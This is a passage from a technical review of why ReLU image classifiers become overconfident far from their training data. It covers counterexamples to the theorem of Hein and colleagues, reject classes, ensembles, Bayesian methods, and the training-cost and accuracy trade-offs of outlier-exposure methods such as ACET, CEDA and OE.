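with $f_2$ the same around $b$. An absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, $|t| = \max(0,t) + \max(0,-t)$. The first hidden layer therefore needs eight units and the second needs two.

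At $a$, the logits are 10 and 0, so the confidence is 99.995%. Confidence falls towards the edge of a diamond around $a$, and the same happens around $b$. Outside the two diamonds, both logits are zero at any distance, so the prediction is exactly uniform.

The theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that no two rows of $V$ are identical in any linear region. Outside the diamonds, both units in the second layer are off, so every entry of $V$ is zero and its rows are identical.

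This example still works if all the weights change slightly. The sum that each second-layer unit subtracts from 1 still grows in every direction, so both units still switch off far away. The diamonds become slightly distorted, but the prediction outside them stays constant and close to uniform. Networks that violate the theorem's condition therefore fill a region of weight space with positive volume.

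A ReLU network needs more than one hidden layer to distinguish two classes while keeping the gap between their logits constant outside some bounded area. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit bends the output along an infinite straight line. If the gap is constant outside a bounded area, the bends must cancel far out along every line. Each bend is equally sharp along its whole line, so the bends cancel everywhere. The gap is therefore constant everywhere, and the network can't tell the classes apart.

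The diamond network only knows two points, but a similar trick works for any ReLU classifier of images. Let $D(x)$ be the total amount by which the pixel values of $x$ fall outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$D(x) = \sum_i \big[\max(0, x_i - 1) + \max(0, -x_i)\big].$$

Now replace every logit $f_k(x)$ with

$$g_k(x) = \max\big(0,\; f_k(x) + C - M\,D(x)\big).$$

$C$ must be large enough that $f_k(x) + C$ is positive throughout the box, and $M$ must be larger than the fastest rate at which any logit can grow per unit of $D$. Inside the box, $D$ is zero, so every logit shifts by $C$ and the probabilities stay the same. Far enough outside it, the last term outweighs the others, so all the logits are zero and the prediction is uniform. Skip connections can carry $D$ past the other layers, so the result is still a ReLU network in Hein and colleagues' sense.

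So ReLU units don't make overconfidence far from the data inevitable, although Hein and colleagues' conclusion holds if adding such a term counts as changing the architecture. For images, it would be simpler to reject any file with invalid pixel values. Neither fix changes anything for inputs whose pixel values are all valid.

Breaking the condition on the rows also isn't enough to guarantee low confidence far from the training points. A network could clip its own inputs with two ReLUs per value, using $\max(0,t) - \max(0,t-1)$. As an image with only positive values gets brighter, the network's output would then become constant, with the same confidence as on a completely white image. That confidence can be high. In the clipping experiment, the plain CIFAR-10 network had over 95% confidence on 99.9% of its nearly white images.

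### Why the training loss doesn't find it

The original classifier $f$ and the modified classifier $g$ give the same probabilities on every valid image, so they have the same cross-entropy on labeled images and the same low-confidence loss on training outliers. ACET's loss is also the same for both, because its search never leaves the box. If training favors one over the other, the reason must be the starting weights, weight decay or gradient descent.

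Hein and colleagues called it "completely open" how training could enforce identical rows in every unbounded region. Training on outliers at larger scales would help only up to some scale. If it reduced the lead to 0.1 at a factor of 1,000 and the lead grew in proportion to the factor, confidence would still reach 99.9% at a factor of about 91,000.

### Does a reject class do better?

Vernekar and colleagues studied this problem in two dimensions, where they could plot a classifier's output over the whole test area. Their two classes were round Gaussian clusters centred at $(-10, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$, and they counted any point more than three standard deviations from both centres as an outlier. The network had two hidden layers of 500 ReLUs. They placed the training outliers just outside the clusters, then tested the network on points from a square of side 100.

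The network trained for uniform predictions was highly confident on many distant test points. When trained with the same outliers in a reject class, the network rejected the test outliers. Results were similar with different numbers of hidden units or input dimensions, and with sigmoid units, although the overconfidence was less extreme with sigmoid units.

Extrapolating along a line shows why a reject class might help. Suppose that the right-hand class leads the other by 9 in logit at the centre of its cluster ($u = 10$), and that this lead falls linearly, by 3 per unit, to 0 at a training outlier ($u = 13$). If no ReLU switches beyond the outlier, the other class leads by 6.9 at $u = 15.3$ and has 99.9% confidence. To keep the prediction uniform, the network must stop the fall just past the outlier, for example by switching on a unit with exactly the opposite slope.

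A reject class doesn't need this cancellation because its logit only has to be the largest far away, whereas the uniform target requires all the logits to be equal there. The reject logit has to overtake the right-hand class's between the cluster and the outlier, and if both lines continue past the outlier, the gap between them keeps growing.

Vernekar and colleagues argue that in each unbounded linear region, the class whose logit grows fastest eventually gets nearly all the probability. If that is the reject class in every unbounded region, the theorem's high confidence becomes harmless, because the network is confident that the input belongs to no real class. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee training will produce such a network.

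A reject class isn't guaranteed to win in every direction far from the training points. In a linear classifier, if the reject class's logit grows fastest along some direction, it grows slowest along the opposite one, so a real class wins there. A ReLU network can avoid this by having different linear regions on the two sides, but the loss doesn't ensure that it does. For example, adding a large multiple of $\max(0, u - 20)$ to the right-hand class's logit would change nothing at the training points, but that class would overtake the reject class further out.

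Surrounding the data with outliers makes such failures less likely in the plane, where three outliers are enough to have one within 60° of every direction from a cluster's centre. With 3,072 pixel values, one outlier covers at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\sin 60^\circ)^{3071} \approx 10^{-192}$$

of all directions, so the same coverage would take about $10^{192}$ of them. Real networks generalize between directions, so they may not need anything like this many. But success in the plane is weak evidence about images.

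Even in two dimensions, good coverage is hard to get automatically. When Lee and colleagues' GAN was trained together with a classifier on the two clusters, it generated outliers close to the clusters but not all the way around them. Vernekar and colleagues, who ran this test, point out that the original demonstration used a classifier that had already been trained on outliers near the boundary and therefore encoded where they should be.

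The reject class's advantage also disappeared when the training outliers filled the whole test square, because both methods then separated the clusters from everything else. CEDA and OE are designed for this situation, and Vernekar and colleagues consider the choice between the two targets arbitrary there. They didn't test either network outside the square. A proof for all distances requires a reject class that dominates by construction, as in one of the architectural changes mentioned at the start, rather than through training.

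### Averaging over many networks

Separately trained networks may extrapolate differently, so their disagreement could reveal an unfamiliar input even if each network is certain. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your Limits* that when a single input feature grows without limit, confidence, entropy and two measures of disagreement all converge to fixed values, for one ReLU network or for an average of several.

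Their proof assumes that $V$ has no zero entries in the final region. The diamond network violates this assumption, but convergence doesn't require it. In the final region, every logit changes linearly along the ray, so the softmax always has a limit. The entries of $V$ affect only the value of that limit.

An ensemble's confidence can settle at a fixed value that is not high. If three of five networks assign a probability near 1 to one class and the other two do the same for another class, the average confidence settles near 0.6, and a threshold might flag the input. If all five assign a probability near 1 to the same class, the average approaches 1 and the disagreement approaches zero. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, Ulmer and Cinà found large, open-ended areas of constant uncertainty for ordinary ensembles. These areas were less apparent in an ensemble whose training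 encourages its members to differ.

Kristiadi and colleagues' Bayesian method averages over infinitely many networks, but only one of them has to be trained. It replaces the fixed weights of the last layer, or of all layers, with a Gaussian distribution around their trained values. For two classes, let $m$ be the mean of the lead and $v$ its variance. The averaged probability is then approximately

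$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Far along a ray, the mean grows like $\alpha$ and the variance like $\alpha^2$, so the fraction approaches a constant and confidence stays below 1. The limit may still be close to 1, however. With $m = \alpha$, it is 0.83 if $v = \alpha^2$ and 0.9997 if $v = 0.04\,\alpha^2$.

Kristiadi and colleagues proved this only for two classes, but they also applied the last-layer version to the ACET networks in the table above. On noise scaled by 2,000, mean confidence fell from 1.000 to 0.160 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.993 to 0.054 on CIFAR-100, but stayed at 1.000 on MNIST. They had also seen a weaker effect on a plain MNIST network, and suspect the variance of the weights was too small there.

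*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, makes the variance grow faster by adding a random function with mean zero and a variance that grows like $\alpha^3$. The function is built from infinitely many ReLUs spread over the whole input space. The fraction then shrinks towards zero, so confidence approaches 0.5. With $m = \alpha$ and $v = \alpha^3$, confidence is 0.62 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.54 at $\alpha = 100$. The proof also covers more than two classes. The added variance is negligible near the training data, so predictions there hardly change.

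Density models, as in Meinke and Hein's classifier, also give a guarantee far from the data. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts how single cells respond to interventions, relies on a similar theorem for a density over a ReLU network's features. That theorem requires the rows of $V$ to be independent, so it wouldn't cover a network that becomes constant far away, like the one with the diamonds.

### When inputs really can go that far

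Pixel values are confined to a bounded range, but dates, doses and sensor readings have no such limit. With data like these, a model's behavior far from the training points can appear at inputs that occur in practice. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, predictions reach their limiting distribution at practical time horizons, such as a few years past the observed dates.

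Uniform predictions aren't always the right goal far from the training data, either. Rocha and colleagues tested models on distant points of a radial chirp, a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. A model that had recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3% of these queries from the training data alone. Ensembles of neural networks were confidently wrong on those queries, while measures based on distance from the data gave them the highest uncertainty. A network trained to be unsure far from its data would avoid the confident mistakes, but it would also leave unanswered some queries that the training data is enough to answer.

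## What do these methods cost in accuracy and training time?

Adding outliers slows training because the network has to process them along with the labeled images. The size of the slowdown depends mostly on whether the outliers are adversarially optimized. Any loss of accuracy is harder to measure. Error on the standard test sets usually changes little, but those sets contain few of the valid images on which lower confidence would do the most harm.

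### Counting passes

A convenient unit is the forward-backward pass. The forward half computes the network's output for one image, and the backward half computes the gradients. Ordinary training takes one pass per labeled image. If training adds $\lambda$ outliers per labeled image and searches around each for $S$ steps, the total is

$$1 + \lambda\,(S + 1).$$

Hein and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$, which gives 2 passes per training image for CEDA, where $S = 0$, and 42 for ACET, where $S = 40$. On CIFAR-10, 100 epochs take 5 million passes with ordinary training and 210 million with ACET, so a run that ordinarily takes one hour would take nearly two days.

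This count somewhat overstates the time a search takes. Computing the output, propagating gradients back to the pixels and computing the weight gradients take roughly equal time. A search step doesn't need the weight gradients, so code that skips them saves about a third of the time per step. The last column of the table includes this saving.

| Training | Passes per labeled image | Time relative to ordinary training |
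|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| OE, fine-tuning for the last 10 of 110 epochs | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| CEDA, or OE from scratch | 2 | 2 |
| CCAT, 40 steps on half of each batch | 21 | 14 |
| Standard adversarial training, 40 steps | 41 | 28 |
| ACET, 40 steps | 42 | 29 |
| RATIO, 7 steps on task images and 20 to 40 on outliers | 29 to 49 | 20 to 33 |

The fine-tuning row compares the whole run, including the initial training, with 100 ordinary epochs and assumes one outlier per labeled image. Hendrycks and colleagues often used about 800,000 web images, or 1.6 per labeled image over ten epochs of CIFAR-10, which would raise the row's figure from 1.2 to about 1.26. If the classifier is already trained, adding OE therefore takes about a quarter of the original training time.

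Hein and colleagues describe ACET's complexity as similar to that of standard adversarial training, which is consistent with the number of passes if both use 40 steps. They also expect attacked noise to reduce confidence faster than plain noise because it is more informative. This may well be true per image, but each attacked image takes 41 passes.

The extra training happens only once, and the finished network classifies an image in a single forward pass. ROSS needs no retraining but runs the network on 25 noisy copies of every input. For networks of equal size, ACET's extra training on CIFAR-10 takes about as much computation as running ROSS's extra copies for 17 million inputs.

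Checking the result can also take a lot of computation. The attack that Meinke and Hein ran on noise images took 5 million gradient computations per network, the same number as 100 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Skipping such a check is risky. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), another version of Meinke and colleagues' paper, tested published ACET and ATOM networks that had been trained for changes of 8/255 (about 0.031). Under changes of 0.01, both ATOM networks and the CIFAR-100 ACET network had almost no robustness.

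### Cheaper searches

The simplest way to reduce training time is to take fewer search steps. A 10-step search would reduce ACET's total from 42 passes to 12, but each step would have to be four times as long to reach the edge of the ball, making it easier to jump over a narrow confident region. Augustin and colleagues found that 20 steps were often too few around outliers, though 7 were enough around task images, where the ball was at most half as wide. A smaller ball may therefore allow a shorter search, but Bitterwolf and colleagues kept 40 steps even in their much smaller balls.

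Training can also reuse gradients. One backward pass can produce the gradients for both the pixels and the weights, so the altered image and the network can be updated together. Repeating this several times on each batch, with proportionally fewer epochs, brings training time close to that of training without a search. This shortcut is established in ordinary adversarial training, but it may work less well for outliers. A network that already gives nearly uniform predictions on noise has weak gradients there, so there is often nothing to correct in the first few steps.

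Attacking fewer outliers also reduces training time. Searching around one outlier for every ten labeled images takes 5.1 passes per labeled image. A larger weight on each outlier could make up for the smaller number, but it would make the updates noisier. ATOM attacks half of its outliers. The published ATOM networks performed poorly, but attacking only half may not be the reason. Overall, there is little evidence that a search using much less computation keeps ACET's robustness. Detecting unaltered outliers doesn't require a search, because networks trained on photographs without one detect them at least as well.

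### Error on clean test images

Hein and colleagues found almost no difference in test error between their three kinds of training. The table gives percentages.

| Dataset | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| SVHN | 3.53 | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87 | 8.87 | 8.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97 | 32.74 | 32.24 |

Each number comes from a single network, so small differences mean little. ACET's apparent gain on CIFAR-10 is 43 images out of 10,000. If the plain and ACET networks share 500 mistakes, another 731 images are misclassified by only one of them. If either network were equally likely to be the one that misclassified each of these images, the difference in their error counts would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{731} \approx 27$ images. A gap of 43 is 1.6 standard deviations, which could easily be luck. This calculation covers only variation from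 the choice of test images. Retraining with different random starting weights adds variation that only repeated runs can measure.

Meinke and Hein's retraining gave a less reassuring picture, again in percent:

| Dataset | Plain | OE | ACET, photograph seeds | ACET, noise seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.8 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| SVHN | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
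| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3 | 24.7 | 25.2 | 26.2 |

With noise seeds, ACET makes 150 more mistakes than the plain network on CIFAR-10 and 290 more on CIFAR-100. Test sampling can't plausibly explain gaps that large, and different starting weights usually change CIFAR-10 error by only a few tenths of a point, so the accuracy loss is probably real for this recipe. It may not have appeared in the original experiment because the plain networks there were much weaker (8.87% error instead of 5.6%), but the noise was different too. Methods that also attack the task images tend to lose more accuracy: on CIFAR-10, clean error rose from 8.3% to 10.1% with CCAT and from 3.8% to 6.5% with RATIO at its smaller radius.

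OE's effect on accuracy depends on the task. It lowered the error on CIFAR-10 by 0.9 points, which would be weak evidence by itself, but Hendrycks and colleagues found the same improvement with a different network, from 5.16% to 4.26%, when they trained with outliers from the start. Fine-tuning left the error almost unchanged at 5.27%. On SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, OE raised the error by about a point, possibly because features that distinguish web photographs also help classify CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, but not digits or clothes.

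### Lower confidence on valid images

In the ideal case, a low-confidence loss doesn't reduce accuracy. The best prediction under OE mixes the true label probabilities with a uniform distribution, which lowers confidence but doesn't change which class is most likely. Test error doesn't measure this drop in confidence.

In Hein and colleagues' experiments, ACET slightly reduced mean confidence on test images, from 0.949 for the plain network to 0.948 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.751 to 0.728 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 reduction is arguably an improvement, because the plain network's mean confidence was 7.1 points higher than its accuracy of 68.0%, while the gap for ACET was 5.0 points.

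However, an average can hide a small group of badly affected images. The drop of 0.023 in average confidence on CIFAR-100 could come from slightly lower confidence on every image, or from about 3% of the images falling to the uniform prediction while the rest didn't change.

Meinke and Hein's classifier, CCU, gives 529 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images less than 11% confidence, yet its error is 5.8%, close to the plain network's 5.6%. CCU's density models reduce confidence without changing the order of the classes, so the classifier may label many of those 529 images correctly. A system that rejects uncertain inputs would still discard them. The equivalent share of low-confidence test images is 1.3% on CIFAR-100 and zero on MNIST.

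Networks can also be uncertain about some valid images for reasons unrelated to outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* examined ImageNet photographs that people had given several correct labels. Ordinary networks were much less certain about these than about other valid images, and uncertainty separated them from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A low-confidence loss could make this problem worse for any multi-label photographs that resemble the training outliers.

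### Valid images under changed conditions

Test sets like CIFAR-10's come from the same source as the training images. In use, a classifier may receive images that are blurred, heavily compressed, or taken with a different camera. A photograph of a dog in fog should still be classified as a dog, but it may lie closer to the training outliers than to the clean photographs of dogs.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested how OE affects such images. It trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with and without OE, using three random seeds for each. The outliers came from TIN-597, the filtered set of ImageNet photographs. Training ran for 100 epochs, with 256 outliers for every 128 labeled images and a weight of 0.5 on the low-confidence loss. The three test sets all contained valid classes:

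- STL-10, without its monkeys, which are not a CIFAR-10 class.
- CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes most of its images from ImageNet.
- CIFAR-10-C, which alters CIFAR-10's test images with 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and JPEG compression.

OE lowered accuracy by over 10% across these sets, and accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell. The paper concludes that training a model to be highly uncertain on diverse outliers makes it generalize worse.

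The formula for the best prediction suggests how low confidence can turn into wrong labels. Suppose there is no doubt about an image's label, and the image has a 90% chance of being in-distribution. With ten classes, the right class should get a probability of 0.91 and each other class 0.01, a gap of 4.5 between logits. If the chance is only 1%, the probabilities are 0.109 and 0.099, and the logit gap is about 0.1. The right class still comes first in theory, but a small error in one logit can put another class ahead.

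The drop might be smaller with other outliers, because STL-10's labeled images and most of CINIC-10's come from ImageNet, as do the training outliers. The network may have learned to make a uniform prediction for anything that looks like a shrunken ImageNet photograph, whatever it shows. That can't explain the losses on CIFAR-10-C, whose images are made from CIFAR-10 photographs.

The drop on clean images also conflicts with the two earlier experiments in which OE improved CIFAR-10 accuracy. Repeated outliers may be the cause. The 2025 training drew about 10 million outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, which contain fewer than 800,000 images, so each image appeared at least 13 times on average. Meinke and Hein drew about 5 million from a collection of 80 million, and they note that this removes the risk of overfitting. Repeating the 2025 experiment with a larger outlier set that doesn't come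 from ImageNet would test both explanations.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a classifier's prediction should be discarded when changes to an image take it outside the conditions in which the model is reliable. A photograph might, for example, be too blurred for anyone to tell a cat from a dog. The paper accepts that no universal boundary separates harmless corruption from damage that makes the task impossible, so it specifies which artefacts a detector should catch. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, similarly says that work on detecting such changes should name the situations in which detection is useful.

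Accuracy alone can't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't measure which predictions the system would reject. Suppose an ordinary classifier labels 800 of 1,000 altered images correctly and accepts all its predictions. A more cautious one labels 700 correctly, but rejects 250 of its 300 mistakes along with 100 correct answers. It accepts 50 mistakes instead of 200, but makes 350 rejections. The cautious classifier is the better choice if accepting a mistake is more than about 2.3 times as bad as rejecting a prediction. That is probably true for a medical scan that a doctor can look at again, but probably not for sorting holiday photographs.

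### Does higher accuracy bring better detection?

If more accurate classifiers were also better at detecting outliers, a loss of accuracy would also mean worse detection. The 56 ImageNet networks of Krumpl and colleagues provide a test, because they share a 50-layer architecture and differ only in their training recipes, none of which used outliers. The correlations below are between accuracy and AUROC over 21 detection scores and eight outlier sets.

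Among networks up to the standard recipe's accuracy of 76.19%, detection improved with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Among more accurate networks, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose (−0.08). Across all 56 networks, the correlation was only 0.04. Most of the networks below 76.19% were trained adversarially, which lowers accuracy and shrinks the gaps between logits, so the positive correlation in that group may partly reflect this one kind of training.

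Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training recipes that blend images or paste parts of one into another. These raise accuracy but bring the features closer together and narrow the range of the largest logits, so task images and outliers overlap more. The choice of score also matters, since the combination of network and score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone.

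Confidence was especially sensitive to mistakes. It separated outliers from correctly classified task images with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified ones with only 0.677. The overall AUROC is the average of these two values, weighted by accuracy, so one extra percentage point of error lowers it by about 0.002. Through this effect alone, the 2.9 points of accuracy that ACET with noise seeds lost on CIFAR-100 would lower the AUROC by less than 0.01. A small loss of accuracy therefore matters little for detection, which depends much more on how training changes the features.

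For networks trained with outliers, Krumpl and colleagues cite a negative correlation between accuracy and detection on large benchmarks, but argue that this result came from a narrow set of highly optimized networks. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* suggests that a network that does both classification and detection may face an inherent trade-off, but adds that grouping each class's features more tightly could help with both.

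### Collecting the outliers

A computer can generate noise easily, but as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes, someone has to scrape, curate or download a set of photographs. Storage isn't a serious obstacle for small images. The 50,000 images that were nearly enough for Hendrycks and colleagues take up about 150 megabytes uncompressed, and the full web collection would take about 246 gigabytes.

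Filtering takes more work. At two seconds per image, checking 50,000 images would take a person about 28 hours, and checking 80 million would take five years without a break. Since a little contamination does almost no harm, checking a sample may be enough. If a random sample of 300 images contains nothing from the task, we can be 95% confident that task images make up less than 1% of the whole set. This check takes ten minutes, but it could miss a rare kind of task image even if the outlier set contains many of them.

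Researchers also have to remove any training outliers that overlap with those used for validation or testing, as Zhang and colleagues do in their current benchmark. Someone building a real system has no reason to remove them and would do better to include the unfamiliar inputs the system is likely to receive. For specialized images, such as medical scans or photographs of machine parts, there may be no large collection to start from.

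An outlier set can also become unusable, as 80 Million Tiny Images did. All the earlier results used it, so Meinke and colleagues had to report results with both it and its replacement, OpenImages, to allow a comparison. They asked other researchers to use the OpenImages results in future.
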